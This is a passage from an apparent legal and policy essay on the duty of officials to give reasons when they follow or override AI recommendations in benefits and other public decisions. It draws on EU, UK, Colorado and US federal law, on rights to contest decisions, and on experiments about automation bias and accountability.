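An authority that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs evidence of what its officials do. Suppose officers at the benefits office decide 10,000 claims a year and override the system in 300. The overrides are good evidence of human involvement, since a machine did not produce those results. The other 9,700 decisions look automatic, and any of those claimants might complain. The office's lawyers will want something in each of those files to show that an officer read it. A duty to give reasons only for overrides would not provide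 this, because it would apply only to the other 300 files.

This gives the authority a reason to impose something like an adoption duty even if no legislature requires it. But the paperwork benefits the office, and the officer will probably see it as one more box to fill in. A cautious legal department might require officers to include the sentence "I have considered all the evidence and reached my own decision", which would take almost no effort but would be poor evidence of human involvement. The incentive is weaker where a statute already authorises automated decisions of the kind the office makes, because the office then has less to gain from showing that a person was involved.

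In December 2023, the EU's highest court made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid. In *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21), a woman who had been refused a loan after a negative assessment by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, asked how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and it maintained that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The referring German court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low.

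The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. The same gap could arise in government when a ministry runs a scoring system and a local office acts on the scores. Polish counsellors hardly ever changed their ministry's profiles, and a court might well have found that the counsellors drew strongly on them. It is less clear how the judgment applies when the same office produces the score and makes the decision.

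The judgment also creates a difficulty for authorities that use accurate systems, because careful officers will rarely override recommendations that are nearly always right. An authority with a very low override rate would need other evidence that its officers had reached their own view, and their specific reasons for following recommendations would be an obvious source.

### The UK's definition of meaningful involvement

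The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health or finances. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations on what qualifies.

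The factor about profiling makes it harder for an office to argue that the officer's part was meaningful if an automated assessment of the claimant's health largely settled the claim. The officer could help the office's case by giving reasons on a point the assessment did not settle, such as why the doctor's letter did not change the outcome.

The 2025 Act also gave most authorities less reason to prove that a human was involved in a decision. It generally allows solely automated decisions if people have safeguards under Article 22C, such as the right to contest the decision. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, including health data. A disability benefits office therefore still has a strong reason to show that its officers are involved, much more so than an office that issues parking permits.

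### Colorado's presumption

A new Colorado law on automated decisions, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, presumes that an AI output mattered unless the organisation that used it proves otherwise. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. If an automated output "materially influences" an important decision that goes against someone, the organisation must tell them within 30 days what role the technology played. They can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output".

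In November 2026, the attorney general adopted rules to implement the law. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, an AI score or recommendation is presumed under these rules to have materially influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

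In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager interviews each candidate, reads their work samples and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of this review. A manager who simply hires the first name on a ranked list cannot rebut the presumption.

The presumption puts most of the burden of proof on decisions that follow the AI, since a decision "not consistent with" the output counts as evidence for the employer. This encourages employers to record why they agreed with a recommendation, much as Article 22 does in Europe. It could also encourage employers to override a few recommendations for show, if they can cite those overrides when someone challenges a different decision.

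Business groups objected to the breadth of the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, urged the state to narrow it to match the statute and complained that nobody had estimated the cost of compliance. The objection to its breadth has some merit, because the statute requires an output to be more than a trivial factor and also to affect the outcome, while the presumption infers both from the fact that somebody looked at the output. But the statute expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions on this point, and the employer knows far more than a rejected candidate about how it made the decision.

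It is unclear whether the rules would apply to a government benefits office. The law's list of covered decisions includes eligibility for public benefits, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), an earlier draft, applied the presumption to all important decisions, not just hiring. But the duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", and the law does not specify whether that includes a public body. A passage on education refers to school districts' complaint and appeal processes, which suggests that the legislature had at least some public bodies in mind. A company that assesses benefit claims under a state contract is much more clearly covered than the state agency that hired it.

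Even where the law applies, claimants cannot sue under it, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Organisations usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. Enforcement is on hold while a court considers a challenge by the AI company xAI. Staney reported in early December 2026 that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

### Federal agencies in the United States

The White House budget office's 2025 memo on AI use by federal agencies, M-25-21, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to government services. AI can meet that test even if an official signs the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the memo's requirements merely by adding a human sign-off, as it might hope to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

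For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice, such as human oversight, but must justify the waiver in writing. The memo does not require officials to write reasons for following or overriding a recommendation, so an official responsible for oversight can approve every recommendation without explanation.

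### Do the mandates expect too much of people?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, collected the main objections to relying on human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper describes assumptions that lawmakers and agencies make about the people who oversee automated systems, and gives examples of how each has failed. It does not interpret the law, but Article 14 could encourage several of these assumptions.

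One assumption is that people with the power to override a system will use it. The EDPS points out that fear of the consequences may hold them back. Article 14 does not mention this defensive deference. In Poland, counsellors had a formal power to override the profiles, but some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

Another assumption is that overseers share the law's aims. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on AI recommendations in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests first. This can also happen in government, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between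 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but internal targets rewarded volume, and many staff sent them out without a proper review.

The EDPS also doubts that explanations from the system will make human oversight effective. In one experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations for antidepressants did more harm when they came with simple, readable explanations. A benefits officer who sees "refuse: claimant can walk 200 metres" may find the recommendation more convincing than a bare "refuse", and also has a reason to copy into the file.

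Supporters of oversight reply that critics are attacking a claim the law does not make. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes AI governance practitioners who said that oversight is not meant to be a catchall and depends on training and authority. Article 14 of the Act supports them, describing oversight as a way to reduce risks that persist after the Act's other requirements, including rules on accuracy and data quality, have been applied. One can think that officials should be able to correct the errors they notice without believing that they catch most errors.

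This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abolish oversight. It also answers part of the Polish example, because Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers authority, and a manager who prohibits overrides has not done so. It is less convincing about staff's fear of overriding, because an office can train its staff, give them formal authority and still count overrides against them in annual reviews. "Necessary support" might cover protection from this, but only if a regulator interpreted the phrase broadly.

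Some scholars also value oversight because it makes an identifiable person responsible for the decision. That is useful if the person can influence the result, but otherwise the person becomes a scapegoat, as *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues. The EDPS makes a similar point and recommends that investigators ask why the system and its procedures allowed an error before asking why the operator missed it.

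In its advice on training, the EDPS mentions that operators might have to explain why they rejected an output, but it does not mention explanations for accepting one. This is hard to reconcile with the EDPS's own criticism. In an office where people already fear overriding outputs, it would add to that fear.

It also offers an alternative for tasks that are not urgent, in which operators record their own decision before they see the system's. An officer who first entered "grant" and then changed it to "refuse" after seeing the recommendation would leave a record of doubt, which case files almost never contain. A reviewer could then ask about those claims, and officers whose first view matched the recommendation would have nothing extra to write. But the office would lose much of the time it hoped to save, because somebody would have to work through every claim without help. Frightened officers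 might also learn to guess what the system will recommend and enter that first.

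## The right to contest a decision made with AI

Human oversight is meant to catch mistakes before a decision is issued. After that, someone usually has to complain to get a mistake corrected. For a complaint to succeed, the claimant must learn that an AI system took part in the decision, get an explanation, have a chance to respond to it, reach a reviewer who can change the result, and receive a remedy. Each step depends on the ones before it, so even a tribunal with full powers is of little use to a claimant who does not know what to argue.

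American courts derive part of the right to contest a government decision from the Constitution. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the state may not take away welfare payments without notice and a hearing. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the amount of procedure depend on what the person stands to lose, how much extra procedure would reduce the risk of error, and the burden it would place on the government.

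### What a claimant can do with the reasons

Suppose a benefits office can send one of two letters refusing a claim. The first says, "The system recommended refusal." The second says, "In your answer to question 7, you said you can walk 200 metres. Your doctor's letter mentions bad days but not how often you have them."

| Step | "The system recommended refusal" | The letter about question 7 |
|---|---|---|
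| Notice | The claimant knows that a system was involved | The claimant may never find out |
| Explanation | None | One finding and the evidence for it |
| Response | The claimant has to argue the whole claim again | The claimant can ask the doctor how often the bad days come |
| Review | The reviewer redoes the case or trusts the system | The reviewer can check the finding against the doctor's new letter |
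| Remedy | A new decision, perhaps after the same recommendation | A corrected finding, which the office can look for in other files |

The first letter is better in one respect, because it discloses that a system was used. A lawyer could also use the letter to argue that the officer never made a decision. But most claimants have no lawyer and would do better with the second letter if it also said that a system had recommended refusal.

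Under the office's override-only duty, officers record reasons only for people who got the money and have nothing to appeal. Claimants who were refused on the system's recommendation need reasons most but have none. An adoption duty would give them reasons, provided that the office sends these to the claimants instead of keeping them for its auditors.

### Where challenges break down

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a study of AI in American public benefits for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, describes notices so vague or contradictory that people do not know what they must prove to get or keep a benefit. Asking the agency can take several trips to an office or hours on the phone. Some agencies withhold information about a system as a vendor's intellectual property, and an expert who obtains it may not have time to study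 it before the deadline.

Even claimants who reach a hearing may find that the reviewer has no real power. According to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, hearing officers often defer to the system, or cannot reach a different decision because the system has replaced the other relevant criteria. If an office has measured "need" by a computer score for years, a hearing officer can check that the assessor entered the answers correctly, but may have no other standard for deciding how much care someone needs. Both writers' organisations are advocacy groups that drew on a workshop and their own experience of fighting such systems, so their report is better evidence of how challenges fail than of the failure rate.

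In *Challenging the Machine*, American researchers proposed building systems to avoid these problems, an approach they call contestability by design (Landau, Dempsey et al., 2024). They based their recommendations on a two-day workshop with officials, technologists and advocates, which key AI developers did not attend despite repeated invitations. They want agencies to consider how people will be able to challenge a system when deciding whether to use it, and to be able to stop using it if it proves too hard to challenge. The recommendations cover decision support as well as full automation. The researchers argue that a credit score determines the decision if a loan officer must refuse everyone who scores 580 or less.

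Two of their recommendations apply directly to the benefits claimant. One is that people must be able to present evidence relevant to the legal test even if the system left it out. If the test is whether a treatment is medically necessary, the factors in the software cannot be the only way to show that it is. The doctor's letter would then count even though the system never processed it.

A system must be able to reproduce its decision when someone challenges it, so the agency has to keep records and old versions of the software. An appeal may come up nine months later, after the vendor has updated the software twice. Generative AI makes this harder, since the same model can give different answers to the same question. The agency should at least keep the original output in the claimant's file.

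Landau and colleagues wanted binding federal standards that built on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The White House budget office's current memo requires a way to appeal high-impact decisions, but affected people cannot enforce it. Landau and colleagues pointed out the same problem with the previous memo.

### The EU's right to an explanation

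Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits decisions, but not critical infrastructure. EU or national law can create exceptions.

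The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act still applies when an official signs the decision, whereas genuine human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It is less clear how much the decision must depend on the AI system's output. Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the output, but the Act's preamble, which Springlex reproduces, refers to decisions based "mainly" on it.

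Article 86 works somewhat like an adoption duty that begins when the claimant asks. If an officer follows a recommendation to refuse, the office must explain what the system contributed. If the officer refuses a claim that the system marked "grant", the refusal is hardly based on the output, and the claimant may have to rely on national law for reasons. The duty falls on the office rather than the officer, so its complaints team could write the explanation weeks later. If the officer recorded nothing at the time, the team would have to guess why the officer agreed with the system.

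The article provides only for an explanation. According to the preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, but other laws have to provide the chance to respond, the reviewer and the remedy.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, took effect on time. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

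A claimant could argue that Article 86 mentions only the Annex III list, and that benefits systems are already on it. The office could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. The office's argument seems slightly stronger, because those rules also exempt some listed systems. Even after 2027, an office with an older system might claim the grace period for public authorities, which covers deployers as well as providers.

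### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: explaining the logic of a score

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result, and the agency resisted, citing trade secrets.

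The court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

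An explanation of how different data would change the result is useful to someone preparing a challenge. The benefits claimant might learn that the system would have recommended a grant if the form had said 40 metres instead of 200, and would then know which answer to dispute. But the explanation would not show why the officer thought 200 metres was right after reading the doctor's letter.

The ruling concerns automated decisions, which since *SCHUFA* can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. Article 86 is meant to cover more of the decisions in which an official plays a real part, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

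### The gap in UK law

Huq explains that, since 5 February 2026, the UK's Article 22C has allowed people subject to a significant, solely automated decision to get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

Good written reasons help prove that an officer was involved, so they can deprive the claimant of these rights. The claimant has probably had a better decision and may have an ordinary right of appeal, but loses the specific right to information. A claimant whose officer clicked "refuse" without reading anything has stronger formal rights, but must discover what the officer did before using them.

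In Home Office asylum cases, a generative AI tool summarises applicants' interviews and an official makes the decision. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that 9% of the summaries in a pilot were inaccurate. The lawyers understood that applicants do not see the summary and are not told that the Home Office uses AI. Although the summary is not a recommendation, an error in it can lead to a refusal. If it omits a date that the applicant gave, for example, the official may call the account vague. The applicant can dispute that conclusion but has no reason to suspect the summary.

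### How appeals change the official's choice

In the earlier model of the official's choice, 20% of wrong refusals and 80% of wrong grants came to light. Under equal duties to give reasons, the official overrode a "refuse" recommendation only when more than 80% sure that it was wrong. If clearer notices and easier appeals brought half of all wrong refusals to light, this threshold would fall to about 62%. Following the recommendation would be as open to blame as overriding it only if 80% of wrong refusals came to light.

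Officers can learn from an appeal only if they hear the result. Where a separate team handles appeals months later, the officer who made the decision may never hear that it was reversed. An officer who does hear can still say that the claimant won with new evidence, or that the AI system was at fault. Reasons written at the time of the decision make those excuses harder to sustain, especially if they leave out evidence that was already in the file, such as a doctor's letter.

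Appeals also put pressure on only one kind of error, because people who receive money by mistake seldom complain.

| | Mistaken refusal | Mistaken grant |
|---|---|---|
| **The official followed the system** | The claimant may appeal | Nobody appeals; an audit may find it |
| **The official overrode the system** | The claimant may appeal, and can cite the system's recommendation | Nobody appeals; an audit may find it, with the override on record |

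Appeals therefore expose officials to challenge for refusing claims, whether or not they followed the system's recommendation. In a benefits office where auditors already look hard for wrongly granted claims, this usefully offsets the pressure to refuse. Where nobody audits, it could push officers towards granting doubtful claims. Criminal courts have less of this problem because both sides can object, as prosecutors did when a New Jersey judge refused to detain Jonathan Mercedes, whereas a benefits appeal usually involves nobody whose job is to find claimants who received too much.

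In inspection and enforcement, the right to contest decisions can push officials toward not acting, which can be more dangerous. A restaurant owner can challenge an order to close, but customers can't challenge an inspector's decision to follow an AI recommendation to skip a visit if they don't know about it. American courts presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce a rule, and Landau and colleagues ask what should happen when AI contributes to such a decision.

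General policy decisions may have no individual challenger. If the minister sells the gas reserve in October on a system's advice, everyone faces a higher risk of a winter shortage. A pressure group might go to court, but judges are usually reluctant to second-guess such choices, and the gas would be gone by January. The minister's written reasons would matter more to Parliament and journalists than to any court.

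Choosing a recommendation system is itself a policy decision of this kind. Landau and colleagues point out that adopting an AI tool resembles making a rule, since it affects thousands of cases, while a hearing deals with only one. A defendant in Kentucky could dispute a risk score, but would struggle to show in a bail hearing that the state had set its cut-off in the wrong place. Landau and colleagues therefore recommend informing and consulting the public before an agency adopts a system, when people can still challenge its design.

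### How many people appeal

Figures on appeals specifically against AI-assisted decisions are scarce, but those from Medicare Advantage give some idea of the scale. In this publicly funded programme, private insurers provide health cover mainly to older Americans, and some use algorithms to help review requests for treatment. According to KFF, a health research organisation, the insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

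Fewer than one refusal in ten was reversed on appeal. Appeals alone cannot show how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and some win by sending in missing documents. The reversals therefore do not establish that 80% of the unchallenged refusals were also mistakes.

Checks that include refusals nobody appealed can measure that better. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) cites federal figures for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Nearly half of its denials in 2022 were either incorrect decisions by human staff or lacked proper notice. The figure combines two failures, but both matter here because people who get no proper notice are unlikely to appeal against a wrong decision.

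Martin and colleagues draw a different lesson from these failures. They think attaching the same procedural rights to every use of AI would slow improvements that benefits offices badly need. Delay also harms claimants. When applications surged in the pandemic, the share of unemployment claims paid on time fell from 97% to below 60%. Following *Mathews*, they would match the procedure to the risk, and favour regular checks of random samples.

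This argument is good against a right to contest the software that scans a form, but much weaker against a right to contest a recommended refusal. Martin and colleagues rank uses of AI by their likely influence on the outcome, and place preliminary decisions that a human reviews just below full automation.

Appeals may also become more common as claimants use chatbots to read refusal letters and draft replies. Landau and colleagues worried about bots flooding agencies with comments on proposed rules, and the same could happen with appeals. But if a letter gives no reason, a chatbot can do little more than write a long appeal covering every possible ground.

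### What a few appeals can reveal

An appeal system that reaches one person in ten may still help the other nine if it uncovers a fault in the software. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. De Liban, then a legal aid lawyer, sued for people whose hours the state had cut. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the case revealed the software did not code cerebral palsy properly. Hundreds of people had received the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

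Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban use a similar error to argue that senior staff should correct the system instead of having caseworkers adjust cases one by one. They suggest that agencies learn from appeals and customer service calls. Landau and colleagues would have agencies monitor the number and subject of the challenges they receive.

Agencies can also ignore the problems that appeals reveal. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several Robodebt cases that averaging a person's income over a year could not prove that they owed a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The people in those cases won, but the scheme continued until late 2019. There is little evidence on how often agencies correct a system after losing appeals, and therefore little on whether appeals make the whole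 system more accurate.

Recording reasons for following recommendations can make a repeated error easier to find. Suppose the benefits office refuses 5,000 claims in a year, and in 400 of them the officer wrongly relied on question 7. At the Medicare Advantage rate, about 47 of those 400 claimants would appeal. If each file records that the officer relied on question 7, someone sorting the successful appeals should soon notice the error and could search for the other 353 cases. If the files record only "agree with recommendation", the office has 47 reversals with no obvious connection and no quick way to find the rest.

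Some faults would still escape. If an error mainly affected homeless claimants who never received their letters, it might produce no appeals at all.

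## What experiments show about accountability and reliance on AI

Researchers can change one thing at a time in an experiment, whereas they can't isolate the effect of a duty to give reasons in the Polish and Kentucky cases. Most of these experiments use students or online volunteers, who have little at stake.

### Reasons for accepting and for rejecting

An experiment from September 2026, reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec 2026), comes close to testing a duty to give reasons both for following and for overriding AI recommendations. Students in an American data science course had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. A language model then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately bad. One cited an invented theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible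 results, and one proposed a structure that did not suit the task. Every student saw a warning that AI can make mistakes.

The main comparison involved 129 students, who all had to accept or reject each suggestion separately. A random half also had to write a brief reason for every acceptance and rejection. Students who wrote no reasons accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who wrote reasons accepted 41%. For sound suggestions, the rates were 81% without reasons and 86% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Writing reasons therefore made the students better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of all of it.

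Requiring more clicks did not have the same effect. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Among students who decided on each suggestion separately without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight. The share was 16% among those who gave reasons, although that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Making officers confirm each recommendation with an extra click would probably have little effect.

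Many of the reasons were poor. Students accepted flawed suggestions because they were "worth adding" or because "it's reasonable", and some pasted the same phrase into several boxes. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. Others rejected it because it did not support their argument, which would have been a bad reason if the theory had been real. Students who accepted everything typically wrote short, superficial reasons, so a supervisor might treat vague reasons as a warning sign.

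The writing itself may not have made the difference. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, those who wrote reasons typically took about five minutes over the eight decisions, and those who did not took two. The extra time may have helped, or being asked for reasons may have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues suggest a cleaner test, in which a comparison group writes something of similar length without evaluating the advice.

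This classroom also differs from a benefits office because half of the suggestions given to the students were flawed. An officer who sees one wrong recommendation in ten, every working day for years, may stop looking for errors. But the students worked anonymously and for no grade, so fear of blame is unlikely to explain the result. A duty to give reasons can apparently improve attention even when nobody will punish a bad answer.

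The experiment had no group that gave reasons only for rejecting suggestions, so it does not compare a symmetric duty with an override-only one. Evidence relevant to that comparison comes from a larger experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. This suggests that effort can discourage people from overriding even without the threat of inspection that Polish counsellors faced.

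Teachers have begun to impose similar duties before there is firm evidence for them. Some Australian university instructors require students to keep a log justifying each decision about AI output in 50 to 75 words. Alshehri and colleagues (2026, discussed by Tao and colleagues) found that students who kept such logs wrote more fluently and rated their own critical thinking more highly. But the logs were part of a wider teaching programme, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

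### When having to justify a decision helps

In psychology experiments, accountability usually means that people expect to have to justify their judgements to somebody. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and asked when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it increases them.

Experiments suggest that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion. It also helps if they do not know what their audience thinks. The audience should want accuracy, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask. It should also ask how people decided, not only how things turned out.

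The effect of having to give reasons depends on whether people know about it before they decide. Someone who expects questions but has not yet decided can prepare by looking for weaknesses in each option. After announcing a decision, the same person would have to admit a mistake to change it, so it is easier to look for arguments that support it. If the benefits officer clicks "refuse" and only then learns that a reason is required, the officer will probably search the file for evidence that the claimant can walk, and may become more confident in a bad decision.

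After the first few claims, an officer who must give written reasons knows to expect the requirement. But an officer who sees "refuse" before opening the file, and half agrees with it straight away, may still write reasons that defend that first reaction. The order in which the software shows the evidence and the recommendation could therefore matter as much as the duty to give reasons.

The audience's views matter because agreeing with them takes less effort than thinking a decision through. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good", and that it sometimes leads people to conform. If the benefits officer's supervisor is known to dislike overrides, a duty to explain every decision to that supervisor could produce more refusals and more polished justifications for them. An appeal judge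 whose views the officer cannot guess would be a better audience for the explanations.

This also helps explain defensive deference. The frightened officer is already highly accountable, but to an audience that obviously prefers one answer. More accountability of the same kind is unlikely to help. The office would have to change who reads the reasons, or convince officers that the readers have no preferred answer.

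Judging people only by results creates a different problem. An officer can read everything carefully, grant a reasonable claim and still learn a year later that the claimant lied. Officers judged this way have reason to avoid the option whose failures get noticed. Asking about the process, such as what the officer made of the doctor's letter, is a way to credit officers for work they can control. This approach suits some tasks better than others, and an office that never looked at results could reward well-kept files even when the decisions were wrong.

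Accountability can also do harm. A later review, Hall (2015), links it to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. These studies did not involve AI recommendations, but they are a good reason not to assume that any duty to explain oneself is better than none.

### Flight simulators and the evidence behind Citron's proposal

Early research on automation bias used simulated cockpits. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

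The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who relied on it missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without an aid missed only 0.2. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.9 of these instructions. Only one student followed none of them. The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

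These students underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it when a glance at the gauges would have shown that it was wrong. This is discouraging for the EU AI Act's approach of making overseers aware of automation bias, since people can know that a system makes mistakes and still not check.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability would reduce errors by having participants in a flight simulation justify their strategies and results. According to Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), these participants missed fewer unannounced events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall.

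Citron cited the work of Cummings, an engineer, when proposing that hearing officers explain their reliance on computers. Cummings's article is mainly about designing military and medical software, and it bases its claim that accountability reduces automation bias on the experiment by Skitka and colleagues. The evidence for Citron's proposal therefore seems to come largely from that experiment's simulated flights. Cummings wrote that earlier research on accountability was of limited use here because it had not involved computers.

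The simulation mainly tested whether accountability made participants check the aid, which is narrower than testing their judgement. They could check it by looking at a gauge that was always right. A benefits clerk who can compare a payment with a payslip is in much the same position, but an officer may read a doctor's letter carefully and still misjudge how often the claimant has bad days. The participants also had to answer for how they had handled the trials, rather than write a reason each time they followed the aid.

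Accountability had a weaker effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had experienced pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling the pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors.

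Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instruction adds little, and officials with years of service might react the same way. The link between feeling accountable and checking does not show that one causes the other, since conscientious pilots probably do both. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier paper from the same research group, also found that it mattered whether people perceived themselves as accountable. It is harder for a government to make officials feel responsible for their answers than to require them to write reasons.

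Later studies with other tasks are small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the better one, but not when the researchers held them accountable. This suggests that accountability helps most when the advice is bad, although four groups of about 13 students each are too few for a firm conclusion.

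In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources jointly with an AI agent and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy. That half shared more with the agent. Sharing more may be good or bad depending on what the agent does with the resources, so the study shows that accountability can change how people work with AI, but gives little evidence about whether they would catch its mistakes.

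### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias in decisions closer to those of a public office. They ran three studies in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants in all. In the first, participants judged a teacher's performance after seeing a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it.

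In the comparison, people did not defer to a computer more than to a person, but they may have deferred too much to both. For the benefits office, that would be just as harmful as deferring too much to the computer alone. Still, the result suggests that rules about following AI recommendations need not assume that people are especially deferential to machines.

The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or a human had made the prediction. The researchers call this tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches an existing stereotype "selective adherence". The third study, with civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in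 which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

A duty to give reasons only for overrides can miss selective adherence. Suppose a benefits officer accepts "refuse" recommendations without question for claimants from one group but reads the file closely for everyone else. The officer would have to explain any overrides that came from the close reading, but not the careless refusals. A symmetric duty would require reasons for those refusals too, but each might look acceptable by itself. Someone would have to compare many files to see the pattern, as with the racial gap in Kentucky's bail decisions.

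In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out to test accountability as a remedy for this bias. They repeated their earlier design but randomly told some participants, before they decided, that they would be accountable for the decision. This timing closely follows the psychological research. Their conference abstract does not report the results, which would be directly relevant to officials' duties to give reasons.

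### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to make people think is to control when they see the recommendation, for example by delaying it or making users ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called such devices cognitive forcing functions. According to Tao and colleagues, the devices made people more critical in adopting AI advice. Users did not enjoy them, and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An office that judges new software by a staff survey might therefore reject the design that best reduces over-reliance.

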